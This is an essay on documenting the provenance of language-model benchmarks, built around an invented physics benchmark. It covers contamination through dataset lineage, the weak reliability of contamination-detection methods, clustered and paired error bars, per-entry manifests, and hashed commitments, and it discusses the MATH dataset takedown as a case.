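*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting test results, would flag a model's scores on a benchmark if two parties' figures differ by more than 5% of the scale. On a scale of 0 to 100, the rule would flag the Multi-challenge scores but not the AIME scores, which have a spread of 3.4 points. That spread is larger than A's lead over B, so a reader who wants to rank close competitors needs a stricter rule.

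When a benchmark changes, its maintainers can link the old and new versions by testing the same few models on both, as *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* recommends. If every model gains about two points and the ranking stays the same, readers can treat the versions as a series. If one model gains ten points and the others gain nothing, the old and new scores aren't comparable.

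### Contamination that nobody can rule out

Contamination distorts a comparison when it helps one model more than another. If model A's training data includes the website that a benchmark's physics questions came from and model B's doesn't, A may reproduce memorized answers to questions that B has to solve. If the developer has published the training data, a reader who knows which page an entry came from can search the data for that page. Without the page, the reader can only search for the entry's released wording, which may miss the original exercise if the benchmark edited it.

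*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how people quickly copy newly released benchmarks into repositories, forums and other datasets, which makes them hard to keep out of later training data.

In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens in post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model that has already learned from a large body of text. They started with 83 popular post-training datasets. AI agents read each dataset's documentation, listed the datasets it drew on, and repeated the process for those. People reviewed the links the agents were unsure about. This produced a network of 430 datasets and 971 links. The team then searched some of the datasets for exact copies of benchmark questions.

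| Training dataset | Benchmark | Test questions found |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-Preview-Dataset | Omni-MATH | 3,502 of 4,406 (79.48%) |
| Big-Math-RL-Verified | Omni-MATH | 2,554 of 4,406 (57.97%) |
| Caco-1.3M | Omni-MATH | 1,672 of 4,406 (37.95%) |
| UltraFeedback | TruthfulQA | 811 of 817 (99.27%) |
| Open-Platypus | SciBench | 526 of 690 (76.23%) |
| Open-Platypus | TheoremQA | 564 of 799 (70.59%) |

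Caco-1.3M inherited more than a third of Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems, from DeepScaleR and Big-Math, two of its sources that both contain the benchmark. Omni-MATH was not itself a direct source, so a developer who looked for benchmark names among Caco's direct sources would have missed the overlap.

The last two rows matter for MMLU-Pro, which takes some of its questions from SciBench and TheoremQA. A model trained on Open-Platypus may have seen the originals of these questions, even if MMLU-Pro itself was never in its training data. Readers can spot this risk because the MMLU-Pro paper names its sources, but they could not spot it for a benchmark whose sources were hidden or lost.

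Li and colleagues can follow only documented links, and their exact matching misses rewritten questions, so the true overlap is probably larger. However, their counts, like the 36,148 copies of test questions that ATLAS found, measure exposure rather than its effect on scores.

Adhikesaven and colleagues found that well-known benchmarks are often used for both training and testing. In the network they recovered, GSM8K, a set of school math problems, has 25 links as a test and 43 as training material, while MMLU has 39 and 14. Many of these links involve a benchmark's official training questions or new material derived from the benchmark, which is different from training on the test itself.

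Developers also treat the same benchmark differently. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Super on data that includes material derived from SWE-bench Verified, and reports the model's score on that benchmark. For the related Nemotron-Cascade, it removed training examples from every repository that appears in SWE-bench Verified. Comparing the two scores directly would therefore be hard to interpret. NVIDIA could apply the stricter filter only because each SWE-bench entry names its repository, whereas a developer who wanted to exclude the source of row 412 would not know what to remove.

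### Can a test of the model replace the missing history?

If a model's training data is secret, a reader might try to detect contamination from the model's behaviour. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three ways of doing this on 25 models. Of 335 verdicts, 201 (60%) were correct.

| Method | What it looks for | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
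| LLM Dataset Inference | Whether the model finds the suspect texts more familiar than similar texts it has never seen | 105 of 144 (73%) |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | The same, but with computer-generated texts for comparison | 25 of 47 (53%) |
| CoDeC | Whether showing the model another entry from the dataset lowers its confidence, a sign that it already knows the dataset | 71 of 144 (49%) |

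CoDeC can also return an inconclusive result, which counts here as a failure.

LLM Dataset Inference works well if the comparison texts, which the model has not seen, are otherwise like the suspect texts. In a controlled test that met this condition, it got 28 of 32 verdicts right. But a benchmark's official training and test questions can differ in difficulty or style, and that difference can produce a false sign that the model has seen the suspect questions. For all three sizes of the model OLMo 2, the method wrongly reported training on questions from MMLU and from DROP, a reading benchmark.

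Post-Hoc Dataset Inference generates unseen texts instead of searching for them, but a benchmark contains too little text to train a good generator. It got 12 of 32 verdicts right with 2,000 documents per dataset, and 23 of 32 with a generator trained on far more. CoDeC can distinguish broad types of data, but it gave similar scores to parts of a dataset that a model was trained on and parts it wasn't.

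Even the overall figure of 60% may overstate how well the methods work. OLMo 2's developers had trained it on only one of the six sets of questions in that part of the study. Always answering "not trained" would have been right in 15 of 18 cases, whereas LLM Dataset Inference was right in 12 and CoDeC in 9.

These methods would struggle even more with the invented benchmark. In this study, LLM Dataset Inference generally used 250 texts from each side to learn the difference and at least 1,000 to test it, but the website supplied only 200 entries. The method also needs similar exercises that the model has never seen, which are hard to find if nobody knows where the originals came from. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that open records of data sources are still the most reliable basis for claims about a benchmark's integrity. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, adds that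 no single detector covers every type of contamination.

Even when contamination can't be ruled out, it may not change how models rank. Balepur and colleagues tested ten models on 12 benchmarks, then removed the questions that their tool had found online, and all ten models kept their ranks. The top models lost about a point of accuracy, but they lost as much when the team removed the same number of questions at random.

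This is reassuring about widely published questions, which most large models have had a similar chance to see. It is weaker evidence about cases where one developer trained on a source and another did not. The tool also misses nearly half of the questions that people can find online, so the "clean" set probably still contains many exposed questions. On MMLU, the models averaged 85% on the questions found online and 75% on the rest. Memorization may explain some of that gap, but easier questions may also be more likely to end up on flashcard sites.

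### Error bars when entries share a source

A score of 70% on 1,000 entries has a standard error of 1.45 percentage points if the entries are independent. Entries from the same source are often not independent. If ten questions are about the same passage, a model that misreads it may get most of them wrong, so these questions provide less information than ten questions about ten different passages.

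Statisticians describe the loss with the design effect, the factor by which shared sources multiply the variance of a score:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of entries per source, and ρ is the correlation between results on entries from the same source. If ρ is 0, sharing a source makes no difference. If ρ is 1, all the entries from one source have the same result and count as one.

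With ten entries per passage and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7. The standard error grows by a factor of the square root of 3.7, from 1.45 to 2.8 points. Suppose two separately tested models score 72.5% and 67.5%. Without the correction, the 5-point gap has a standard error of about 2.0 points and is significant, because it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. With the correction, the standard error is 3.9 points, and the gap would have to reach 7.7 points to be significant.

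Miller gives a formula that works directly from the results and allows groups of different sizes:

SE(clustered) = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

SE is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of entries, sᵢ is the score on entry i, and s̄ is the average score. The sum covers every ordered pair of different entries from the same source. If the average is 0.7, a pair the model gets right contributes 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, a pair it gets wrong contributes (−0.7) × (−0.7) = 0.49, and a pair with one right and one wrong contributes 0.3 × (−0.7) = −0.21. For unrelated entries, these contributions cancel on average. If a model tends to get whole groups right or wrong, the sum is positive and the error grows.

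Miller applied the formula to Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The last column of the table below gives the correlation that would explain each result, estimated from the design effect.

| Benchmark | What the entries in a group share | Entries per group | Ordinary error | Clustered error | Approximate correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | A passage | 16 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 0.5 |
| RACE-H | A passage | 3 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.1 |
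| MGSM | A problem, in ten languages | 10 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 0.3 |

The error triples on DROP. MGSM has nearly the same group size and correlation as the worked example, so the example's figures are realistic for at least one benchmark.

Correlations can also be much higher or lower than this. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, used GSM-Symbolic, where each template produces many versions of a school mathematics problem. Versions from the same template had a correlation of about 0.74. When Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from 100 templates, the scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With ten problems from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and the usual 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the time. In SWE-bench Verified, coding tasks from the same repository had a typical correlation of only 0.03.

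Readers of the invented benchmark's paper can't tell which of these cases applies, because the formula needs a label for each entry's source and the release has none. They can only calculate the gap required under different assumptions, here with ten entries per source and scores near 70%.

| Correlation within a source | Standard error of one score | Smallest significant gap between separately tested models |
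|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 points | 4.0 points |
| 0.03 | 1.6 points | 4.5 points |
| 0.3 | 2.8 points | 7.7 points |
| 0.74 | 4.0 points | 11.1 points |

Inferring the hidden sources from the results doesn't help either. Qiu grouped MATH-500, a set of competition problems without source labels, by subject and difficulty, and found a correlation of 0.40. Subject and difficulty can therefore produce the same pattern as a shared textbook.

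Even with labels, a benchmark with very few sources can't show how much sources differ. In Qiu's extreme case, all 40 tasks came from one repository, and intervals based on resampling repositories never contained the true score. Using the correlation from earlier tests of other models on the same benchmark restored coverage to about 95%. This fix is practical for established benchmarks, but for a new one, researchers would have to choose a similar benchmark and hope that its correlation carries over.

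Wider error bars don't always change the conclusion. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compares research proposals by four models in 1,200 pairs. The pairs come in groups of six that share background literature. Treating each group as a unit widened the error bars by 11% to 27%, but the order of the four models stayed the same in all 10,000 resamples.

### The paired comparison

A comparison of two models is more precise when both are tested on the same file, because both answer the same easy and hard questions. Miller recommends calculating the difference between models A and B on each question instead of comparing their totals. The difference is 1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong.

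Suppose A alone is right on 130 of the 1,000 entries and B alone on 100, which gives A its lead of 30. The paired standard error is

√((0.230 − 0.030²) / 1,000) = 1.5 points

Here 0.230 is the share of entries on which exactly one model is right, and 0.030 is the average difference between the models' scores. A's lead of 3 points is 1.98 standard errors, just over the significance threshold of 1.96. If we had only each model's total score, the standard error would be 2.0 points and the same lead would not be significant.

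The pairing cancels out what the models have in common, but not the advantage one of them has on a particular source. If A is unusually good at the exercises from one website, the score differences on those exercises are also correlated, and the formula for clustered errors should use the differences instead of the scores. With ten entries per source and a correlation of only 0.1 between the differences, the standard error rises from 1.5 to 2.1 points and A's lead is no longer significant.

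Software makes these analyses easy once the source labels exist. The Python library *evalci* (2026) calculates paired comparisons and intervals for grouped questions. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the methods to more than two models.

### From the file to the subject

The invented paper might present its benchmark as a test of physics, and a reader might conclude from A's lead that A is better at physics. Error bars don't justify this conclusion. Miller treats the questions as a random draw from an imaginary, infinite population of questions, and the error bar describes how the score would vary between draws. If a team picked 200 exercises by hand, the population is something like "exercises that this team would have picked", and few readers are interested in how models perform on that population.

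The choice of tasks can shift a score without widening its error bar. When Qiu chose SWE-bench repositories with equal probability, so that small ones counted as much as large ones, the average score was 3 to 4 points below the score on all 500 tasks. Adjusting for task difficulty removed most of this bias. Without source labels, a reader of the invented benchmark can't make a similar adjustment for sources.

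Rankings are often more stable than scores, since a harder selection of questions lowers every model's score. But rankings can still change when models have different strengths. Yang and Wang found that the pairs of models they compared gave different answers to between 16% and 76% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, so a different mix of questions could change which of two close models scores higher. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), which sorts 839,000 entries from 54 benchmarks by features such as subject and skill, found that rankings can shift when the mix changes.

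The selection can also target one model. For example, if a model beats GPT-3 on the 437 filtered questions in TruthfulQA, part of its lead may come from the removal of questions that GPT-3 could answer. TruthfulQA's paper describes the filter, so a reader can allow for it, but a paper that cites only a homepage as its source may not mention a similar filter.

### One source in several benchmarks

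Wins on two benchmarks are weaker evidence if both took their questions from the same source, as is also true of the speech datasets derived from WSJ0. We can calculate how much weaker the evidence is.

Suppose the invented benchmark shares its 500 entries from the earlier dataset with a second benchmark, also of 1,000 entries, and A leads B by 3 points on both. Suppose also, for simplicity, that every entry is separate evidence and the paired standard error is 1.5 points on each benchmark. If the benchmarks had no questions in common, the standard error of the average lead would be about 1.1 points. With half of the questions shared, it is about 1.3 points, because the two files contain only 1,500 different questions and 500 of them count twice. If the files were identical, it would still be 1.5 points, because the second result would add no evidence.

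MMLU, MMLU-Redux and MMLU-Pro share questions, as their names suggest. All 5,700 questions in MMLU-Redux come from MMLU, as do all the law questions in MMLU-Pro, so an average of the three scores would count some MMLU questions three times. Two benchmarks with unrelated names and no source labels can overlap just as much, but the overlap is harder to see.

Even specialists can miss that benchmark entries share a source. GSM-Symbolic has three difficulty levels, and all 250 of its templates derive from the same 100 GSM8K questions. Qiu first split the templates within each level into two groups, one for estimating the correlation and one for checking the estimate. Depending on the split, between 28 and 37 of the roughly 35 original questions in the first group also appeared in the second, through templates from another level. Splitting the templates by original question instead barely changed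 the main result, but it made the correction look less effective for a score that gives a model 16 attempts at each problem. Qiu could find and fix the mistake because each template has a known original.

Training datasets have the same weakness. Li and colleagues report that 46.48% of the examples in open-instruct-v1 are redundant, because its makers included one dataset twice, once directly and once as part of a larger dataset.

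### Rescoring on the traceable entries

A reader who has each model's result on every entry can rescore the models without the untraceable entries. For example, a reviewer might trace all 800 entries from the repository and the earlier dataset but none of the 200 from the physics website, which has closed.

| Entries | Model A | Model B | Only A right | Only B right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 720 | 690 | 130 | 100 |
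| 200 untraced | 170 | 130 | 50 | 10 |
| 800 traced | 550 | 560 | 80 | 90 |

A leads by 30 correct answers overall, but B leads by 10 on the 800 traced entries. B's lead is 1.25 percentage points with a paired standard error of 1.6 points, so it could easily be chance and doesn't show that B is the better model. However, A's whole advantage comes from entries whose origin nobody can check.

Removing any 200 entries will change the totals, so it helps to compare the result with random removal, as Balepur and colleagues did for their ranks. If 200 random entries are repeatedly removed from this file, A's lead should average 24 and usually fall between 12 and 36, so a 10-entry deficit is far outside the usual range.

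Chance is therefore a poor explanation, but contamination is not the only alternative. Untraced entries are rarely a random sample of a benchmark. In this benchmark, the website questions are calculations that the team picked by hand and edited heavily, while the rest may mostly test recall. If A is simply better at calculation, dropping the website questions removes the ones that test that skill. Such a cut can also affect subjects very unevenly. In MMLU-Pro, dropping the questions that don't come from MMLU would remove nearly all the engineering questions and none of the law questions.

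Which model scores higher overall depends on the mix of questions. A scores 85% on the website entries and B scores 65%, while on the traced entries they score 68.75% and 70%. A therefore scores higher overall whenever questions like those from the website make up more than about 6% of the total. They make up 20% of the benchmark and none of the traced subset, and there is no particular reason to treat either share as representative of physics.

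A reader can test the explanations against each other. If the 800 traced entries include 150 calculations of similar difficulty, and A also leads by about 20 points on those, it is probably better at calculation. A tie would make memorisation of the website a more likely explanation. The reader can also change the numbers in the questions. For example, if the copper block in row 412 is 3 kg instead of 2 kg, the answer becomes 69.3 kilojoules. A model's score on a set of such variants should be about the same as on the originals if it has learned the method, and lower if it has memorised the answers.

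Entries can also have faults unrelated to their source, which rescoring by source would not reveal. When Balepur and colleagues removed questions that broke at least two rules of good question writing, some models moved two ranks, although removing the questions found online had not changed any model's rank.

A reviewer can usually trace an entry because a public copy exists, and a model may have learned from that copy. Some untraced entries may be unpublished questions that the makers wrote and forgot to label, which would make them the least contaminated in the file. Rescoring on only the traced entries is therefore a good way to check whether a result depends on questions of unknown origin, but a poor way to remove contamination. Removing it requires entries that first appeared after both models' training data ends, and identifying them requires a date for every entry.

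## What to publish with each entry, and reasons to withhold it

Whoever copied the copper exercise had its page open and could have saved the URL in seconds. A manifest keeps such details in a fixed place for every entry. The table shows what a full record for row 412 might contain.

| Field | Record for row 412 | What a reader can check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable identifier | PHYS-0412 | Whether two people mean the same entry | Where the entry came from |
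| Source address | The page with the exercise | Whether the page has exercises of this kind | Whether the page has changed |
| Snapshot | An archived copy from 14 March 2025 | The page's wording on that day | Which exercise the team used |
| Position in the source | Exercise 7 and its worked solution | Whether the exercise matches the entry | Whether the solution is right |
| Checksum of the original text | The code for exercise 7 as copied | Whether another copy has exactly the same wording | How far a copy differs if the codes don't match |
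| Changes made | Cut "Use the table above"; added copper's specific heat; a model extracted the answer | Whether these steps produce the entry | Whether the entry is a good question |
| Licence | None on the page; site terms saved | Whether the terms allow republication | Whether the site owned the exercise |
| Date | Copied 14 March 2025 | Whether the copy is older than the release | Whether the team recorded the true date |

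With the position and the list of changes, a reader could explain the wrong answer in row 412. The worked solution gives 46,200 joules and the release gives 46.2 joules, so the error arose when the model extracted the answer. A reader could also detect an edit missing from the list, because the recorded steps would not produce the released text.

The row number is a poor identifier, since deleting row 10 would turn row 412 into row 411. Versions of a dataset need stable identifiers too. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) lists one permanent identifier for a frozen version of its data and another for the newest version. The manifest should cite a frozen version for the 500 entries from the earlier dataset, because the newest version may have different questions next year.

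Some benchmarks already publish most of these fields. *f2x50* (2026), a benchmark for translating Fortran programs into other languages, gives each repository's address, exact commit, revision date and licence, along with the evidence for the licence. For tests derived from particular code, it also gives the original file and line numbers. Its rules require a new version number for any correction. For exam questions, a short label can be enough. *HARP* (2024) labels each of its 5,409 mathematics problems with the contest, year and problem number.

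### Questions that anyone can derive again

If a program generated a question, the manifest can record the program's inputs. *FactoryBench* (2026) has 69,691 questions about sensor readings from industrial robots. A program generated them from 21 templates and about 15,000 recorded robot runs. For a separate set of 102 questions, an expert worked out the answers from the raw readings.

A question entered this set only if its text, with the digits normalised, matched an entry in the official generator's output byte for byte. The team excluded any question written by hand at any point, even if it looked sound. Each accepted question comes with the recording it uses, the position of the excerpt, an explanation of the answer and the code that calculates it. Anyone can download the data again, run the code and compare the results.

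The text match is weaker than it sounds because, as with the copper exercise, normalising the digits can make questions with different numbers match. A reader still has to check the numbers against the recording. A second solver who had not seen the answers worked through 20 questions and reproduced the answers to 19. But the 102 questions are few compared with the whole benchmark, and the paper states that they do not certify any others.

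In an earlier test for the same benchmark, an expert answered 60 questions and got 49 exactly right. The team then lost the question-by-question record and cannot recover it, so readers can't examine the other 11 answers.

### Checksums for content that stays elsewhere

Benchmark makers may not have permission to republish everything they collect. *Malicious SkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines 13 public sources of "skills", packages of instructions and scripts that extend AI agents. The benchmark has 9,740 skills, 7,505 of them malicious, and tests programs that try to detect the malicious ones.

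Each record has the benchmark's own identifier, the source's identifier for the same item, the frozen version of the source and the licence. It also has two checksums, one of the exact text and one of the text with uniform line endings and no stray spaces. The second still matches if a copy differs only in formatting. Removing exact duplicates reduced 8,414 malicious records to 7,562, and matching on the second checksum removed only 23 more.

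Wang and colleagues treat the main text of each skill separately from its full package. They publish the exact main text of 9,735 skills. The other five contained sensitive login details, so they publish cleaned versions that differ from the text used in the experiments. For full packages from three of the sources, their policy is to publish only metadata and checksums. A user can get the recorded version of such a package from its original source and verify it with the checksum, but can't recover the package from the checksum if the source disappears.

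A careful manifest also can't include information that a source never recorded. One of the 13 sources mixes skills found in real use with generated ones and provides no reliable way to tell them apart. It contributed 3,944 of the 8,414 malicious records, or 47%. Wang and colleagues marked the origin of all 3,944 as unresolved rather than guess from file names or similar texts.

### Results for every entry

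Rescoring models without the website entries requires the manifest and each model's result on each question. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), a position paper, calls on researchers to publish questions, test conditions, replies and scores in a common format. Its archive, OpenEval, has over 160,000 entries and more than 10.7 million replies from 444 models, though the number of models per dataset ranges from 11 to 252.

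These results can point to faulty questions even when nobody knows the source. One useful measure is discrimination, the correlation across models between the score on one question and the total score on all the others. It should be positive, because stronger models should be more likely to answer a question correctly. The paper reports discrimination for 567 MMLU questions, using results from 66 models, and some values are near or below zero. Row 412 would probably have a low value, since strong models would get no credit for the right answer, while a weaker model that confused the units might match the answer key.

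OpenEval's format would not show where row 412 came from, though. Its "source" fields hold the benchmark's name and version, with optional links to its paper and dataset, so for row 412 they would lead back to the invented benchmark. Adding the manifest's fields would give readers the source labels they need for clustered error bars and for rescoring.

### Keeping the test out of training data

The best-known reason to publish less is that models can be trained on whatever is public. In a Hugging Face discussion, *Where to find the mentioned benchmark datasets?*, a leaderboard's author declines to release the test questions so that a high score reflects a good model rather than one trained on the test.

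A manifest can add to this risk. The address for row 412 leads to a worked solution that a developer could train on or a model with web access could look up during the test. References to pull requests may also reveal the fixes hidden from the agents being tested, both in the multimodal version of SWE-bench and in *SWE-PolyVision* (2026), another benchmark of software tasks with images.

The position paper replies that published entries help developers filter the test out of their training data and help outsiders check whether they did. Source addresses help developers exclude both the original page and the benchmark's copy. This is a good argument where developers are careful, but publishing this information offers no protection against a developer who would train on the test to get a higher score.

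A user in the Hugging Face discussion objected that nobody can judge the quality of a hidden test, and suggested releasing some questions while keeping others confidential. *FactoryBench* does this, withholding 15% of its questions. It withholds whole robot recordings, so no public question uses the same recording as a private one. The equivalent for the physics website would be to withhold every exercise from a given page. If the public and private sets are equally difficult, a model that does much better on the public questions may have trained on them.

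*QuArch* requires users to agree to conditions before they get the questions, stores the answers in encrypted form in the test program, and keeps a further set of questions private. Encryption keeps the answers out of ordinary web crawls, but the program has to decrypt them for scoring, so a determined user could probably copy them.

Makers can also delay the release. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes an exam with public rules and secret problems. Entrants submit a fixed version of their model before they see any problem, and the organisers publish the problems and the test program after scoring. They could publish the manifest at the same time. But outsiders can't check any sources when the scores first appear, and later models can train on the problems once they are public.

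A named auditor could trace a random sample of the hidden entries to their cited sources before the entries are published. Readers would have to trust the auditor, because they could not repeat the work until then.

### Copyright and the MATH dataset

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) introduced MATH, a widely used set of 12,500 mathematics problems, and describes them as problems from high school competitions. *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022) says many of them are on a general contest page on the website of Art of Problem Solving, a mathematics education company.

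On 2 January 2025, Art of Problem Solving (2025) asked Hugging Face to take down the MATH dataset. The company reported in its notice that over 10,000 of the problems had a similarity score of 95 or more with problems in Alcumus, its online practice system. It thought that comparing the remaining 2,000 or so with older versions of its problems might reveal more matches. *HARP*, released a few weeks earlier, also describes MATH as apparently copied from an older version of Alcumus.

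Hugging Face has disabled access to the dataset, according to its *Dataset Card for Mathematics Aptitude Test of Heuristics (MATH) dataset*, which cites a notice under the DMCA, a US copyright law. The card confirms the takedown but not every claim in the notice, because a website can act on such a notice without a court ruling.

If the company's account is right, "high school competitions" was an incomplete description of the source. According to the notice, the company's staff wrote some of the problems and all of the solutions. For example, a geometry problem about a circular fountain came from a 2005 contest, but an employee wrote its solution. A manifest for MATH would therefore need to list separate sources and licences for the problem and the solution. The dataset card has only four fields (problem, solution, level and type), and its section on source data is blank.

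Leaving out sources for fear of such a notice is understandable, but it did not protect MATH, because the company could compare the dataset with its own texts. Source labels can also reduce the number of entries lost to a complaint. If the physics website objected to the invented benchmark, the makers could withdraw the 200 entries labelled as coming from that site and keep the other 800. Without labels, they would have to search for the 200 or take down the whole file.

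The takedown did not remove every copy of MATH either. In a GitHub discussion started by Chenxi622 (2025), a contributor suggested on 10 January loading the same problems from another address. Art of Problem Solving had also asked Hugging Face to remove datasets derived from MATH, which it had found mostly by searching for similar names and for citations. A record of each dataset's sources would have made that search easier.

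When a licence forbids republication, benchmark makers can publish identifiers and let users get the content themselves. *Generative Retrieval for Reverse Target Fishing with a Proteome-Scale Benchmark* (2026), which concerns the proteins a molecule acts on, omits the raw measurements but gives their identifiers in two chemical databases. Readers can use these identifiers to check individual labels, but the paper acknowledges that they cannot rebuild the benchmark's data splits from scratch with the release alone.

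### Private and harmful material

A source's URL can identify a person even if the entry doesn't. If a team bases a medical question on a patient's forum post and removes the patient's name and town, the URL would still lead readers to the original post. The team should therefore withhold the URL and publish only the forum's name and perhaps the year.

Approved researchers could see the full record. Access to MIMIC-IV, a collection of hospital records, is similarly restricted. *TensorCommitments* (2026) notes that users need credentials from PhysioNet, the site that hosts it. However, *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* points out that registering users does not remove the underlying restrictions on private or licensed data.

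How much harmful content to publish depends on how dangerous it is. Wang and colleagues released nearly all of their malicious texts, which researchers need to build detectors. The case for secrecy would be stronger for a benchmark with instructions for making a toxin. Its makers could publish the topic, date and type of source for each entry, and let an auditor compare the texts with their cited sources.

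### Plain checksums and secret values

A checksum identifies a text without containing it, but it may not fully solve these problems, because how much it hides depends on who else has the text. Suppose the makers withhold the copper exercise but publish its SHA-256 checksum, a code of 64 characters. Nobody can practically work out the exercise from the code, but anyone who already has the exercise can calculate its checksum and see that the two codes match.

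A developer with a copy of the website could do this for every exercise on it. Even with 20,000 exercises, the calculation would take about a second and show which ones are in the test. The developer could then take care to remove those exercises from the training data or, if dishonest, train on them.

Short, predictable texts are even easier to identify. A century has about 36,500 dates, so a program can recover a date of birth from its plain checksum by trying them all.

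Plain checksums also fail to match slightly altered copies, such as the two versions of the fountain problem, which differ in the typesetting marks around a number. Benchmark makers should therefore publish the rule they used to normalise the text.

To hide a public question, the makers can add a secret value before they calculate the checksum:

code = SHA-256(secret value + text)

The secret value is a long random number. If it has 128 bits, there are about 3 × 10³⁸ possibilities, far too many to try, so a developer who has the copper exercise can no longer tell whether it is in the test. An honest reviewer can't tell either until the makers reveal the secret value.

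Cryptographers call such a code a commitment. According to *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), the code must leak nothing about the text, and nobody should be able to find a second text that fits the same code. If the makers publish the codes with the benchmark and reveal the secret values a year later, readers can confirm that nobody replaced the texts in the meantime. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes a similar procedure for model evaluations, with the commitments on a blockchain.

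Each entry should have its own secret value. The makers can then reveal 60 of these values to an auditor without exposing the other 940 entries. If all entries shared one value, an auditor who received it could test any public exercise against the whole list.

This method still depends on the makers, who may lose the secret values or refuse to reveal them. A successful check proves only that they had the text when they published the code. To show that the text came from the physics website, they would also need the archived page.

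### The cost to authors

Keeping records takes time, and dataset work already earns researchers little credit. For the invented benchmark, a program could fill in most of the manifest for the 800 entries from the repository and the earlier dataset. Recording the 200 website entries at a minute each would take a little over three hours. Reconstructing the same details after the release would take much longer, and some pages might have disappeared by then.

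Each test already produces a result for every entry, so publishing these results requires no new model runs. According to the position paper, the remaining work is converting the data to the common format, checking it and uploading it, and shared software can do part of this. Somebody also has to store and correct the archive for years, which needs lasting funding.

The makers of an older benchmark may no longer have the details. They can start with the entries that decide close comparisons between models, filling in what they know and marking the rest "unknown". In the invented benchmark, those are the website entries, because they account for all of model A's lead.
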